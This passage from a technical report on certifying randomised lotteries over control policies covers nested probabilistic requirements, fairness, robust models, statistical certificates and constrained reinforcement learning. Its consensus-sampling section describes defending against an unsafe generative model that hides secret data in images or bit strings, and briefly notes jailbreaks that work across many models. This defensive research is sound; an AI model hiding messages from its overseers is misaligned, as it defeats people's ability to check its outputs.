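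The standard definition of PCTL does not settle which reading to use. In the chains that Ohlmann et al. and Bordais et al. describe, a history records what has happened in the world, and it includes the draw only if the modeller adds it. The certifier should therefore ask who relies on the inner probability. Suppose an emergency crew evacuates people whenever the chance of recovery is below 0.8. If the crew can't see the draw, it has to evacuate in every run that reaches s, which is 55% of all runs. If it can, it evacuates only in the 5% where policy 2 is running and recovery is impossible. But if the requirement is meant to limit the risk under whichever policy is running, the recorded reading is the right one. An operator who replaces the lottery with a single occupancy-matching policy, which doesn't store the draw, can use only the hidden reading.

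If the draw must stay hidden, the parties can lower the inner threshold. In the example, 0.72 is enough, because then both s and safety qualify and every run passes. A looser bound holds for any lottery with one draw before the run. Suppose that under each component at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs reach a next state with a recovery probability of at least c, and call the other runs exceptions. The probability the observer assigns to the current run being an exception is at most δ on average, so by Markov's inequality it is η or higher in at most a fraction δ/η of runs. In the remaining runs, the recovery probability is at least (1 − η)c. With δ = 0.1, c = 0.8 and η = 0.25, at least 60% of runs reach a state from which the system recovers with probability at least 0.6, whatever the lottery's weights.

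### Limits that hold at every point of every run

The limit does not carry over in the example because policy 2's certificate allows exceptions in 10% of its runs. If no component policy has any exceptions, the limit carries over even when it is hidden which policy was drawn.

To prove this, let F be a future event, such as recovery or reaching a good state within 5 steps. Suppose that under every component, F has a probability of at least c after every history that the component can produce. Now take any history h that the lottery can produce. By Bayes' rule,

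P(F | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(h)·Pᵢ(F | h) / Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(h)

where Pᵢ(h) is the probability that component i produces h, and the sums include only components that can produce it. The right side is a weighted average of the probabilities Pᵢ(F | h). Each of these is at least c, so their average is too.

The 5-step requirement from Bordais and colleagues therefore carries over. They also allow comparisons, such as "the chance of a good state within 5 steps is always at least twice the chance of a bad state within 10 steps", and this one carries over too. For the mixture, the first chance minus twice the second is an average of the components' differences with the same weights, and none of those differences is negative.

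The result also holds for an observer who sees less than the full history, such as only the current state. That observer's probability is an average over the histories that lead to that state, and the probability given each history is at least c.

The operator draws one component at random and uses it throughout, so a verifier only has to check each component at the points on its own graph that it can reach by itself.

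To certify a nested requirement, the certifier therefore checks whether its inner limit holds under every component at every point where the requirement applies. If the requirement applies only to the next state, checking all possible next states is enough. If the requirement is only that the limit hold at *some* point, the test may fail, because different components can meet the limit at different points.

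### Requirements that compare users or runs

Equal treatment is a *hyperproperty*, a requirement that compares several runs, in this case the results for different people. Suppose a lender has a lenient policy that approves applicants with a credit score of at least 600, and a strict one that requires 700. Under either policy, two applicants who both score 650 get the same answer. If the lender draws a policy separately for each applicant, with equal probability, then half the time one is approved and the other rejected.

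*Equal treatment* can mean equal chances or equal outcomes, and the separate draws give only equal chances. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a randomised classifier as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. An applicant's chance of approval is then the total probability of the classifiers that would approve them, so identical applicants have identical chances. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) objects that the same person may still get a different result each time. It also warns that an attacker who keeps trying will probably find a mistake within a few hundred attempts, even if the classifier is right 99% of the time. The lender has a similar problem if each application triggers a new draw, because a rejected applicant can apply again. Someone who scores 650 then has an 87.5% chance of approval within three attempts.

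**Equal chances.** Some requirements compare two probabilities, for example "approval rates for two groups must be within five percentage points of each other". Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, study such comparisons, including ones between different starting states, such as "success from here is at least twice as likely as from there". They use the fact that when a policy is drawn by lottery, any weighted sum of these probabilities equals the average of its values under the individual policies, weighted by their chances of being drawn. Such comparisons therefore carry over unless they contain a hidden "or". The earlier reversal, in which human review appeared to make harm more likely, can't happen here because the starting state is fixed before the draw, whereas in that example the policies influenced which runs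 a human reviewed.

As with the stormy and calm months, the weights must not vary with the situation. Suppose one policy approves 90% of each group and another approves 50%. If the first policy has a weight of 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other, the mixture approves 82% of one group and 58% of the other.

The 2026 benchmarks of Gerlach and colleagues include seven cases that compare the chances of success from two starting states. In four of them, the comparison holds for every memoryless deterministic policy but not for every policy, because a policy with memory can behave differently depending on where it started. The comparison also holds for a lottery over the memoryless deterministic policies if its weights are fixed, but it may fail if the weights depend on the starting state.

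**Equal outcomes.** If one draw covers both applicants, their two results belong to the same run. "Both get the same answer" is then an ordinary event, and a limit on its probability carries over. With separate draws, the probability of different answers is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ·wⱼ·Dᵢⱼ

where Dᵢⱼ is the probability of different answers when policy i handles one applicant and policy j the other. Certificates of equal treatment cover only the terms with i = j. In the loan example these are zero, but the two mixed terms are both 1, so the formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one half.

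The test compares every pair of components, as well as each component with itself. Let Dᵢⱼ be the probability that component i's answer for one applicant differs from component j's answer for another. If every Dᵢⱼ is at most ε, the probability that the mixture gives the two applicants different answers is also at most ε, whatever the weights. With ten components and identical applicants, this takes 45 extra checks. Storing one draw for everyone who must be treated alike avoids these checks, but then the whole group gets either the lenient policy or the strict one.

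### What current model checkers can verify

A particular lottery is usually much easier to check than lotteries in the general theory. If each component has a finite memory, the lottery is a finite Markov chain with a separate copy of each component, like the graph used earlier to check certainties. This chain records the draw, so a standard PCTL checker can evaluate the recorded reading directly. Gerlach and colleagues note that the established model checkers PRISM and Storm can also search for policies that meet several limits at once.

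The hidden reading is harder to check because the verifier has to track the observer's probability for each component, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values as the run goes on. If a requirement has a fixed time limit, the verifier can list all the histories, but their number can grow exponentially with the limit.

Finding a policy that meets a nested requirement is harder still. Bordais and colleagues study requirements that must hold at every point and look only a fixed number of steps ahead. They prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a suitable deterministic policy exists, even one with unlimited memory, but that no algorithm can do this for randomised policies. The literature is inconsistent about PCTL as a whole. Bordais and colleagues describe the problem as undecidable for policies with memory, while Ohlmann and colleagues list the randomised case as unknown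 because the existing proofs concern slightly richer logics. For a smaller set of nested safety requirements, Ohlmann and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds a policy whenever some policy could meet the requirement even if every probability limit were slightly tighter. A verifier can still check components that already exist.

A tool's answer to a nested question can also mean two things. Bordais and colleagues distinguish *synthesis*, which uses one policy for the whole formula, from *model checking*, which may use a different policy for each probability. In the recovery example, a tool that looks for the best policy at each level might combine one policy that reaches s with another that recovers from it, even if no single policy does both. Such an answer does not certify a component or a lottery. If the tool instead proves each lower limit for all policies, and the formula contains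 no "not" in front of a probability, the result also holds for every lottery.

Gerlach and colleagues built a prototype on top of Storm that compares probabilities by turning each comparison into a calculation of expected rewards. In one test, it checked that processes passing a token around a ring all have the same probability of receiving it again and again. It handled about two million states in 35 minutes, nearly all spent building the model, while an older tool, HyperProb, ran out of time at about 500 states.

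Their 2025 paper includes an example relevant to the random draw itself. John von Neumann proposed getting a fair coin toss from a biased source of random bits by taking two bits, using the first if they differ, and trying again if they don't. The toss is exactly fair if the bias never changes. Gerlach and colleagues let the probability of a zero vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from bit to bit, and verified that the probabilities of the two results still differ by at most 0.05. An operator who used this method with such a source to choose evenly between two policies would therefore get weights between 0.475 and 0.525.

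Requirements that compare whole runs step by step need a *self-composition*, which is a model of two copies of the system running side by side. A self-composition can be built for a fixed lottery, but it can be very large. Three components with 10,000 states each give about 900 million pairs of states. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) proves that the general problem over all policies is undecidable. It becomes decidable for deterministic policies without memory, but most lotteries are not in that class, so a tool that covers only such policies does not automatically cover lotteries over them. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) offers two partial methods. One lets a single combined policy control all the copies, which allows more behaviour than separate policies could produce, and the other considers only policies with a limited number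 of memory states.

Gerlach and colleagues list nested probabilities, step-by-step comparisons of runs, and systems with hidden states as future work for their method. A nested requirement with a hidden draw involves both nested probabilities and a hidden state. The certifier can avoid the problem by checking the inner limit at every point each component can reach, or by showing the draw to everyone who relies on that limit.

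## Allow for errors in the world model and in the certificates

A lottery's guarantees are only as reliable as the world model and certificates they depend on. Engineers often estimate the model's transition probabilities from limited data, and a certificate based on tests has some chance of being false.

### A set of possible world models

A *robust MDP* replaces the single world model with a set of models that differ in their transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a simple way to build the set from data. Each transition probability can take any value within a margin of its observed frequency, and the margin can be wider where there are fewer observations. A policy has a robust certificate if it meets the requirement in every model in the set.

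Suppose component *i* causes harm with probability Pᵢ(H | m) in model m, and this is at most c for every component and every model. The averaging identity holds within each model, so

P(H | m) = Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(H | m) ≤ c

for every m, including the worst one. The lottery therefore inherits the robust bound, whatever the shape of the set. The same goes for every other requirement that a lottery inherits in a single model, because the certifier can apply the earlier proof to one model at a time.

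This can save a lot of work. Grand-Clément proves that deciding whether a policy's worst-case return is below a given number can be NP-hard, even for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. In a survey, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) report that the problem takes polynomial time if the set is convex and *rectangular*, meaning that the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in another. A verifier can enlarge a set until it is rectangular, and the resulting bound is still valid but usually looser.

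### Hedging between models

A lottery can also have a better worst case than any of its components. Suppose there are two possible models, and policies A and B (not the earlier grid policies) cause harm with these probabilities:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Even lottery | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An even lottery between the two policies has half the worst case of either policy alone, because the policies do badly under different models. If the lottery picks A with probability w, its worst case is 0.10 times the larger of w and 1 − w, which is smallest at w = 1/2.

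This works only if the world cannot respond to the draw. A saboteur who knew which policy was running might be able to bring about model 1 against A and model 2 against B, and the probability of harm would then be 0.10 again. In general, the lottery's worst case is

- maxₘ Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(H | m) if the model cannot depend on the draw
- Σᵢ wᵢ·maxₘ Pᵢ(H | m) if it can.

The first is never larger than the second, and the second is at most c if every component has a robust certificate for c. So the inherited bound holds in both cases, and only the extra benefit of hedging depends on keeping the draw secret. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann) likewise assumes a randomizing device that is independent of every uncertain factor.

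Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions and one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising this probability makes one action worse and the other better. If an imagined opponent, called "nature" in this literature, can set the probability after seeing the action, the guaranteed expected reward is 55. If nature must set it before seeing the action, the agent can guarantee 75 by choosing each action with equal probability.

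The benefit of hedging can also disappear if the set includes a model in which A and B both cause harm with probability 0.10, because the lottery's worst case then rises to 0.10. Some robust certificates implicitly include such models by letting the probabilities after each action vary independently, so that every action can be at its worst in the same model. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that this makes guarantees more conservative. Before claiming a benefit from hedging, the certifier should check that the set of models describes real links between the policies' risks.

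Over a long run, the system's own actions may reveal which policy was drawn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the system keeps returning to a state with two actions, and only one, not known in advance, leads to a reward. If the world never changes, drawing one action at the start and repeating it gives half the maximum reward in expectation, and so does tossing a fresh coin at every visit. But if the world can change in response to past actions, the repeated action can be the wrong one at every visit after the first. Fresh tosses still succeed half the time, though in a system where switching is dangerous they would need their own safety proof.

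A policy that learns can do better in the unchanging world. It chooses at random on the first visit, sees whether the action worked, and takes the right one from then on.

### Choose weights for the worst case

Statisticians call a rule *minimax* if it has the smallest possible worst-case expected loss. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, study a decision-maker who chooses at random from a fixed list of rules. They show that the worst-case loss is a convex function of the weights, so a search can approach the best lottery without getting stuck at a merely local optimum. For policies and world models, their algorithm works as follows:

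1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. Find the model in which the current lottery has the highest expected loss.
3. Multiply each policy's weight by exp(−η × its loss in that model), where η is a fixed step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the average of the weights over all rounds.

If losses lie between 0 and M and there are I policies, 2M²·ln(I)/ε² rounds are enough to come within ε of the best possible worst case. For ten policies that each cause harm with probability at most 0.10, 461 rounds are enough to come within 0.01. Step 2 is the difficult part because finding the worst model can be a hard problem.

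How much randomizing can help varies. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) finds that plans without randomness often already achieve the best worst-case result, but that randomizing helps significantly when it does help. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proves that the loss from ruling out randomized policies can be arbitrarily large.

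The parties might agree on weights other than the minimax ones. If they set a limit of 0.05 in the example above, the lottery would meet it, but each of the two policies it combines would break it on its own.

### When every certificate uses the same wrong model

Hedging doesn't help against an error that affects every policy equally. Suppose a grid model leaves out ice storms, and in the real world every policy causes a blackout with probability 0.3. Any lottery over those policies also causes a blackout with probability 0.3. Ten certificates from this model provide no more evidence about ice storms than one does.

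If the model's error is small, it is enough to loosen the certified limit. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any event in the next state is within δ of the true probability. One can then simulate the model and the real world side by side so that they diverge with probability at most δ at each step. As with rare switching, these probabilities add up, so over T steps a certified limit of c becomes c + δT. The same correction applies to every component, and therefore to the lottery.

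Guarantees that hold with certainty are more fragile, because a single transition missing from the model can invalidate the proof, however rare that transition is. Using a set of models doesn't necessarily solve this. Suilen and colleagues note that robust methods often assume every model in the set allows the same transitions, which keeps computation manageable. Under that assumption, a real transition missing from one model is missing from all of them.

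The averaging identity also holds only if every certificate refers to the same model or set of models. In the example with A and B, a verifier who used only model 2 for A and only model 1 for B would find zero risk for each. Averaging these figures gives zero for the lottery, but the lottery's probability of harm is 0.05 in both models.

### Certificates that may be false

A statistical certificate is 99% reliable if the procedure that produced it has at most a 1% chance of certifying a policy that breaks the requirement. With ten such certificates, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the individual chances, or 10%, so all ten are true with probability at least 90%. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if the same data went into all ten certificates. Independent errors would raise the figure only to 90.4%. To reach 99% for all ten together, the certifier can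 require 99.9% for each.

The certifier has to count every policy tested, including those that failed. If a developer tests 1,000 unsafe policies and each has a 1% chance of passing, about ten will pass, and a random mixture of those ten would contain only unsafe policies.

If a component with weight w has a false certificate, the worst possibility is that it always fails. When the other components meet a limit of c, the lottery's failure probability is then at most

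(1 − w)·c + w

which is less than w above the limit. That can still be a large increase. With ten equal weights and a limit of 0.001, one component that always fails raises the lottery's failure probability to about 0.101, a hundred times the limit. To keep it below 0.002, the bad component's weight would have to be about 0.001. Capping the weights therefore gives little protection unless the cap is close to the failure probability that the parties can tolerate.

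Another way to combine the risks is to average over possible certification errors. Suppose the operator fixes ten policies and their weights in advance, and runs the lottery only if all ten pass a test that is 99% reliable. Before the tests, the expected weight of wrongly certified policies is at most 1%, so the overall probability that the lottery runs and then fails is at most c + 0.01. The same bound applies to a thousand policies. It may not hold if the operator chooses the weights after seeing the results, because policies that did well by luck may get more weight. The union bound still applies in that case because it covers all the certificates at once.

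### Testing the lottery as a whole

An operator might instead test the lottery directly. If the lottery's failure probability is at most c, a component with weight w fails with probability at most c/w, because it contributes w times its failure probability to the total. A lottery with a 1% failure rate could therefore include a component with weight 0.05 that fails 20% of the time, or one with weight 0.01 that always fails.

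Recording which component ran in each test helps trace failures, but it doesn't make up for having few tests of a rarely chosen component. If n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the whole lottery, 3,000 clean runs give a limit of 0.1%. A component with weight 0.05 ran in only about 150 of those tests, so its limit is about 2%, which equals the lottery's limit divided by the component's weight (c/w).

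The result of testing the whole lottery also applies only to the weights used in the test. If the component weights change from wᵢ to vᵢ, the new failure probability is at most c times the largest ratio vᵢ/wᵢ. Doubling one component's weight while reducing the others can therefore double the bound.

*PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, handle changes in weights better. The operator chooses reference weights v before testing, and then tests every policy on the same n independently drawn scenarios. One standard version guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that for every choice of weights w at once,

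true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √[ (KL(w‖v) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

Both rates are averages over the policies, weighted by w. The term KL(w‖v) equals Σᵢ wᵢ·ln(wᵢ/vᵢ) and grows as the final weights move away from the reference weights. The guarantee covers all weights, so the parties can bargain after seeing the test results.

For example, with ten policies, equal reference weights, 10,000 scenarios and δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes margin is 2.2 percentage points for an even lottery and 2.5 points if all the weight goes to one policy. Ordinary confidence bounds for each policy, combined by the union bound, give a smaller margin of 1.9 points and cover every policy individually. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful for lotteries over a huge or infinite family of policies, such as neural networks with randomly perturbed parameters, where a union bound would be useless or impossible.

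A PAC-Bayes bound of this kind does not show that each component is safe. If the bound is 3%, a component with weight 0.03 could fail every time. The bound also gives only a weak guarantee for a single policy that the operator draws once and then uses for years. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its failure rate exceeds ten times the bound is at most 1 in 10. Some later versions do bound the failure rate of the drawn policy, with high probability over both the data and the draw. All these bounds assume that the test scenarios come from the same distribution as the situations the system will meet in use.

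### Consensus sampling

If one of five equally weighted components always fails and nobody knows which, the lottery fails at least 20% of the time. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose an alternative for AI models that generate text or images. Their method returns an output only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it. It treats each model as a *source*, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The operator sets two numbers: s, how many of the k sources to rely on as safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

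1. Pick one of the k sources with equal probability and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k sources gives to this output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with probability equal to the result.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

With five sources and s = 4, suppose four safe sources each give an output probability 0.02 and the unsafe one gives it zero. The average of the four smallest probabilities is 0.015 and the average of all five is 0.016, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.015/0.016, or about 94%. If the unsafe source gives an output probability 0.5 and the others each give it 0.0001, the acceptance probability is about 0.1%.

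Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s sources. In each round, the probability of drawing and accepting a particular output is the average of all k sources' probabilities for it, multiplied by the acceptance ratio. This product equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, which is no larger than the average over the safest s sources. Summing over all unsafe outputs bounds the risk per round by the average risk of those sources, and there are at most R rounds. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody can check by looking at the output.

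The algorithm sometimes abstains. For each output, take the average of the s smallest probabilities that the sources assign to it, and let Z be the sum of these averages over all outputs. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so all R rounds fail, and the algorithm abstains, with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Z depends on how much the sources agree. The *overlap* of two sources is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. If at most one of three or more sources is unsafe, Z is at least 1/s times the largest overlap between two safe sources.

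The table compares consensus sampling with a plain mixture of five sources. One source always fails, and the other four each have a risk of 0.1%.

| Method | Risk at most | Abstentions if the safe sources are identical | Abstentions at most, if two safe sources overlap by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 20.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 0.1% | 25% | 95% |
| Consensus, R = 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 77% |
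| Consensus, R = 10 | 1% | about 0 | 60% |
| Consensus, R = 50 | 5% | about 0 | 8% |

The risk is also at most 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s sources, so with an overlap of 0.2 it stays below 2% however large R is. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a better multiple than 1/Z, so a method must sometimes abstain when sources hardly overlap.

The guarantee depends on choosing s correctly. If two of the five sources always fail and s is still 4, the safest four include one of them, and the bound is at least 25%. Setting s to 3 would cover this case. The method fails if all the sources share a fault, just as hedging fails if there is a shared modelling error. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), some of which work on many models.

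Consensus sampling would be harder to use on policies for a power grid. Each policy would have to propose a complete plan that the operator could discard before acting on it. Kalai and colleagues leave systems that act over repeated interactions to future work. They also count abstaining as safe, but a grid always needs someone or something to dispatch power. And parties often want a lottery because they prefer different policies. If one policy always schedules power cuts and another never does, their overlap is zero, and consensus sampling would always abstain.

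### Experiments on consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Two of the three sources were the ordinary image generator Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same generator to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. A plain mixture would return such a picture a third of the time. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

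These figures fit the theory, which predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% here. But the test was easy. The two safe sources were identical, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave its own picture probability one, which made it easy to spot. With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with a rate of unsafe pictures as high as 12%.

In a second experiment, the sources produced strings of 64 bits, and the unsafe one hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits. The algorithm suppressed long secrets much more effectively than short ones. A safe source produces a given one-bit secret half the time by chance, so seeing that bit is hardly evidence of an unsafe source.

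Real models may overlap far less. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models overlapped very little on long texts, even when trained by identical methods, because small differences in wording multiply. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. It stores the rejected outputs and, after R rejections, shortlists those with the highest acceptance probabilities. From the shortlist it returns the output with the largest total probability under the n − s sources that rate it most likely, where n is the number of sources. The risk bound becomes

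R × (average risk of the safe sources) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where ρ is the probability that the fallback returns an unsafe output. The paper treats the second term as negligible because Z is above zero, but Z also has to be large compared with 1/R. With Z = 0.05 and R = 10, the algorithm uses the fallback 60% of the time.

The paper's experiments simulated the sources' probabilities, using outputs from Qwen language models for the safe ones. When unsafe models were in the minority, the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model rose from 20% to 83%, and abstentions fell from 72% to zero. But the share that ended with an answer from an unsafe model also rose, from about 8% to 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, that share rose from about 16% to 32%. In these tests, the original method would therefore be better for an operator who can safely do nothing. If doing nothing is dangerous,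 the operator has to compare the harm from abstaining with the harm from the extra unsafe answers.

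## Decide whether every policy in the lottery must meet each hard floor

A *hard floor* is a safety requirement that the parties will not trade for any other benefit. Suppose they limit the probability of a blackout to 0.2% a month. They still have to decide whether that limit applies to the lottery before the draw or to the policy that runs. If it applies to the lottery, it is an *ex ante* floor, and the certifier averages the blackout probability over all the policies. An *ex post* floor requires every policy that could be drawn to meet the limit on its own.

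### Dilution

A policy that fails 10% of the time, drawn 1% of the time, adds only 0.1 percentage points to the lottery's failure probability. If the other policies fail 0.1% of the time, the lottery fails with probability

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%

It therefore meets an ex ante floor of 0.2%, even though one of its policies has fifty times the permitted risk.

More generally, suppose the other policies fail with probability c₀, below the limit c, and the dangerous one fails with probability q, above it. The lottery stays within the limit as long as the dangerous policy's weight is at most

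(c − c₀) / (q − c₀)

This is about 1% here, and about 0.1% for a policy that always fails. A lottery can include any policy, however dangerous, and still meet an ex ante floor of this kind if the policy's weight is small enough. The same is true of limits on expected cost, as long as the dangerous policy's expected cost is finite.

### The case for exclusion

The average applies before the draw, but only one policy runs afterwards. Suppose the operator keeps the drawn policy for five years, or 60 monthly runs, and failures in different months are independent. If the draw selects the 10% policy, the chance of at least one blackout is 99.8%, and the expected number of blackouts is six. Before any draw, the chance that this policy will cause at least one blackout over the five years is 1% with a single draw and 5.8% with a new draw every month, but monthly draws make a long series of blackouts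 very unlikely.

A shared draw also concentrates the harm in space. If 1,000 grids share one monthly draw, then in one month out of a hundred the 10% policy makes about 100 of them fail together, and neighbouring grids can do little to help.

Commitment is also a problem, because once the parties know that the 10% policy is running, those who insisted on the floor will want to stop it. If they can, the lottery never really included that policy; otherwise, they have agreed in advance to run something they consider unacceptable. Consensus sampling can tolerate an unsafe source because it screens every output, which a plain lottery doesn't do.

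Finally, dilution leaves little room for error. If the dangerous policy's true failure rate is 20% instead of 10%, the lottery's failure rate rises from 0.199% to 0.299%, well above what the floor allows. The parties also have to repeat the calculation whenever they change the weights, whereas an ex post floor on a probability holds for any weights.

### The case for admission

Exclusion can be expensive. Suppose a floor limits expected cost to 1, and the operator has two policies:

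| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0 |
| Risky | 10 | 4 |
| Lottery, three parts cautious to one part risky | 4 | 1 |

The lottery meets the limit exactly and earns a reward of 4. Excluding the risky policy cuts the reward to 2 and leaves the permitted cost unused.

Suppose the operator also has a third policy with reward 3 and cost 1. This policy passes an ex post floor, but the lottery fails it despite having the same expected cost and a higher expected reward. Supporters of admitting the lottery can reasonably ask why an expected cost of 1 is acceptable from a single policy but not from a lottery.

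With two floors, excluding every policy that breaks either one may leave no policies. For example, if both limits are 1 and one policy has expected costs of 0 and 2 while the other has 2 and 0, each policy breaks a floor, but an even lottery between them meets both. Similarly, no policy without randomness could meet both limits for Main and Randour's commuter.

The parties can also overestimate the cost of exclusion if they exclude policies at the wrong stage. Li and colleagues point out that deleting unsafe policies from the Pareto curve, where neither party can gain without the other losing, doesn't generally leave the best trade-offs among the safe policies. For example:

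| Policy | Benefit to party 1 | Benefit to party 2 | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| L | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| M | 5 | 5 | No |
| N | 4 | 4 | Yes |

A search over all four policies drops N because M is better for both parties. If the parties delete M after the search, K and L remain, and an even lottery between them gives each party 3. If they remove M before the search, they find N, which gives each party 4. Excluding M then lowers each party's payoff by 1 instead of 2.

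### The lottery rewritten as one policy

An operator can get around an ex post floor on expected cost by replacing the lottery with a single randomised policy. Suppose each policy in the first table consists of a single action. A policy that takes the risky action with probability 1/4 has an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 1, which is within the limit. This policy therefore satisfies the ex post floor even though it behaves identically to the lottery, which fails it.

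The same trick works for longer runs. As shown earlier, a single randomised policy can match a lottery's occupancy measure, and therefore its expected total cost. So if the operator may redefine what counts as one policy, an ex post floor on expected cost is no stricter than an ex ante one.

Two lotteries with the same behaviour can also get different verdicts. In the earlier grid example, policy C has an 8% risk of a blackout in stormy months and none in calm ones, and policy D has the reverse. Half of all months are stormy, and the limit is 5%. A new policy, E, acts like C in stormy months and like D in calm ones, so its risk is always 8%. Another, F, does the opposite, so its risk is always zero.

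| Lottery | Risk of each policy | Risk of the lottery | Ex post floor of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw between C and D | 4% and 4% | 4% | Met |
| Even draw between E and F | 8% and 0% | 4% | Broken |

In a stormy month, either lottery acts like C half the time and like D half the time, and the same is true in a calm month. The two lotteries therefore produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. No test of their behaviour could tell them apart, and the verdict depends only on what the operator draws and stores. (A floor that applied separately to stormy and calm months would reject both lotteries.)

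An ex post floor must therefore specify when a random choice counts as resolved. Counting every internal coin toss would exclude most randomised policies, because nearly all of them have some unlucky sequence of tosses that breaches the floor. Counting only draws made before the run would let a developer avoid the floor by moving the draw to the first step. A workable compromise is to count any random choice that commits the system for longer than an agreed period, such as a day. The floor then applies to the system's behaviour given that choice, averaged over events in the environment. The randomised policy that takes the risky action with probability 1/4 would pass if it made a new draw every hour, but fail if it kept the first result for a month. However, a system that switches every hour needs its own safety proof, as the two-drug example showed.

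This difficulty disappears for floors that must hold almost surely, meaning with probability one, because a lottery meets such a floor exactly when every policy with positive weight meets it. If the probability of a violation is zero, it remains zero given any event that has positive probability. It therefore doesn't matter when the randomness counts as resolved, or how the operator divides the behaviour into policies. Giving a dangerous policy a very small weight doesn't help either, since the lottery would still violate the floor with positive probability.

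### How averages hid violations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves a policy by running it and observing the results. When expected cost has a limit, *primal-dual* algorithms apply a penalty for each unit of cost. They raise the penalty if the current policy's expected cost is above the limit and lower the penalty if the cost is below it.

The cautious and risky policies show what can go wrong. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the cautious policy scores 2 and the risky one scores 10 − 4λ, so the algorithm chooses the risky policy when λ is below 2. Suppose λ starts at 1.95 and changes each round by a tenth of the difference between the cost and the limit.

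| Round | Penalty λ | Policy chosen | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | Risky | +3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | Cautious | −1 |
| 3 | 2.15 | Cautious | −1 |
| 4 | 2.05 | Cautious | −1 |

After round 4, λ is back at 1.95 and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost is exactly 1, so a lottery over the policies from these rounds meets the limit. This is the same lottery as before, with a 3/4 chance of the cautious policy and a 1/4 chance of the risky one. But the algorithm never settles on an acceptable policy, and one round in four exceeds the limit by 3.

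*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *error cancellation*, a term from earlier work by Efroni and colleagues. It distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. *Weak regret* adds the cost minus the limit over all rounds, so a very safe round can offset an unsafe one. As Müller and colleagues note, an algorithm can be unsafe in every second round and still have zero weak regret. *Strong regret* adds only the amounts above the limit. In the table, weak regret is zero after every cycle, while strong regret grows by 3 each cycle.

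They also show that this happens in practice. They randomly generated a small problem with five states, five actions and five steps per run, and made the reward conflict with the safety limit. A standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the limit for as long as they ran it. Their version, which adds terms to damp the oscillation, settled. However, the standard algorithm looked better when judged by weak regret.

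Their theoretical guarantee is modest. Over K runs, strong regret is at most a constant times K^0.93, so the bound on the average violation per run shrinks in proportion to K^−0.07. Reducing that bound to a tenth takes roughly 10¹⁴ times as many runs. The algorithm did much better in the simulations, which used settings chosen by experiment. The guarantee also covers only most runs, because an algorithm with no prior information about its environment can identify unsafe actions only by trying them.

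### Guarantees for the final policy

Another approach is to prove a guarantee for the last policy an algorithm produces, called the *last iterate*. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that averages and mixtures hide oscillation, which matters most in safety-critical systems. Their methods converge to an optimal policy that meets the limit. If the designer tightens the limit slightly during training, the final policy doesn't violate the original limit.

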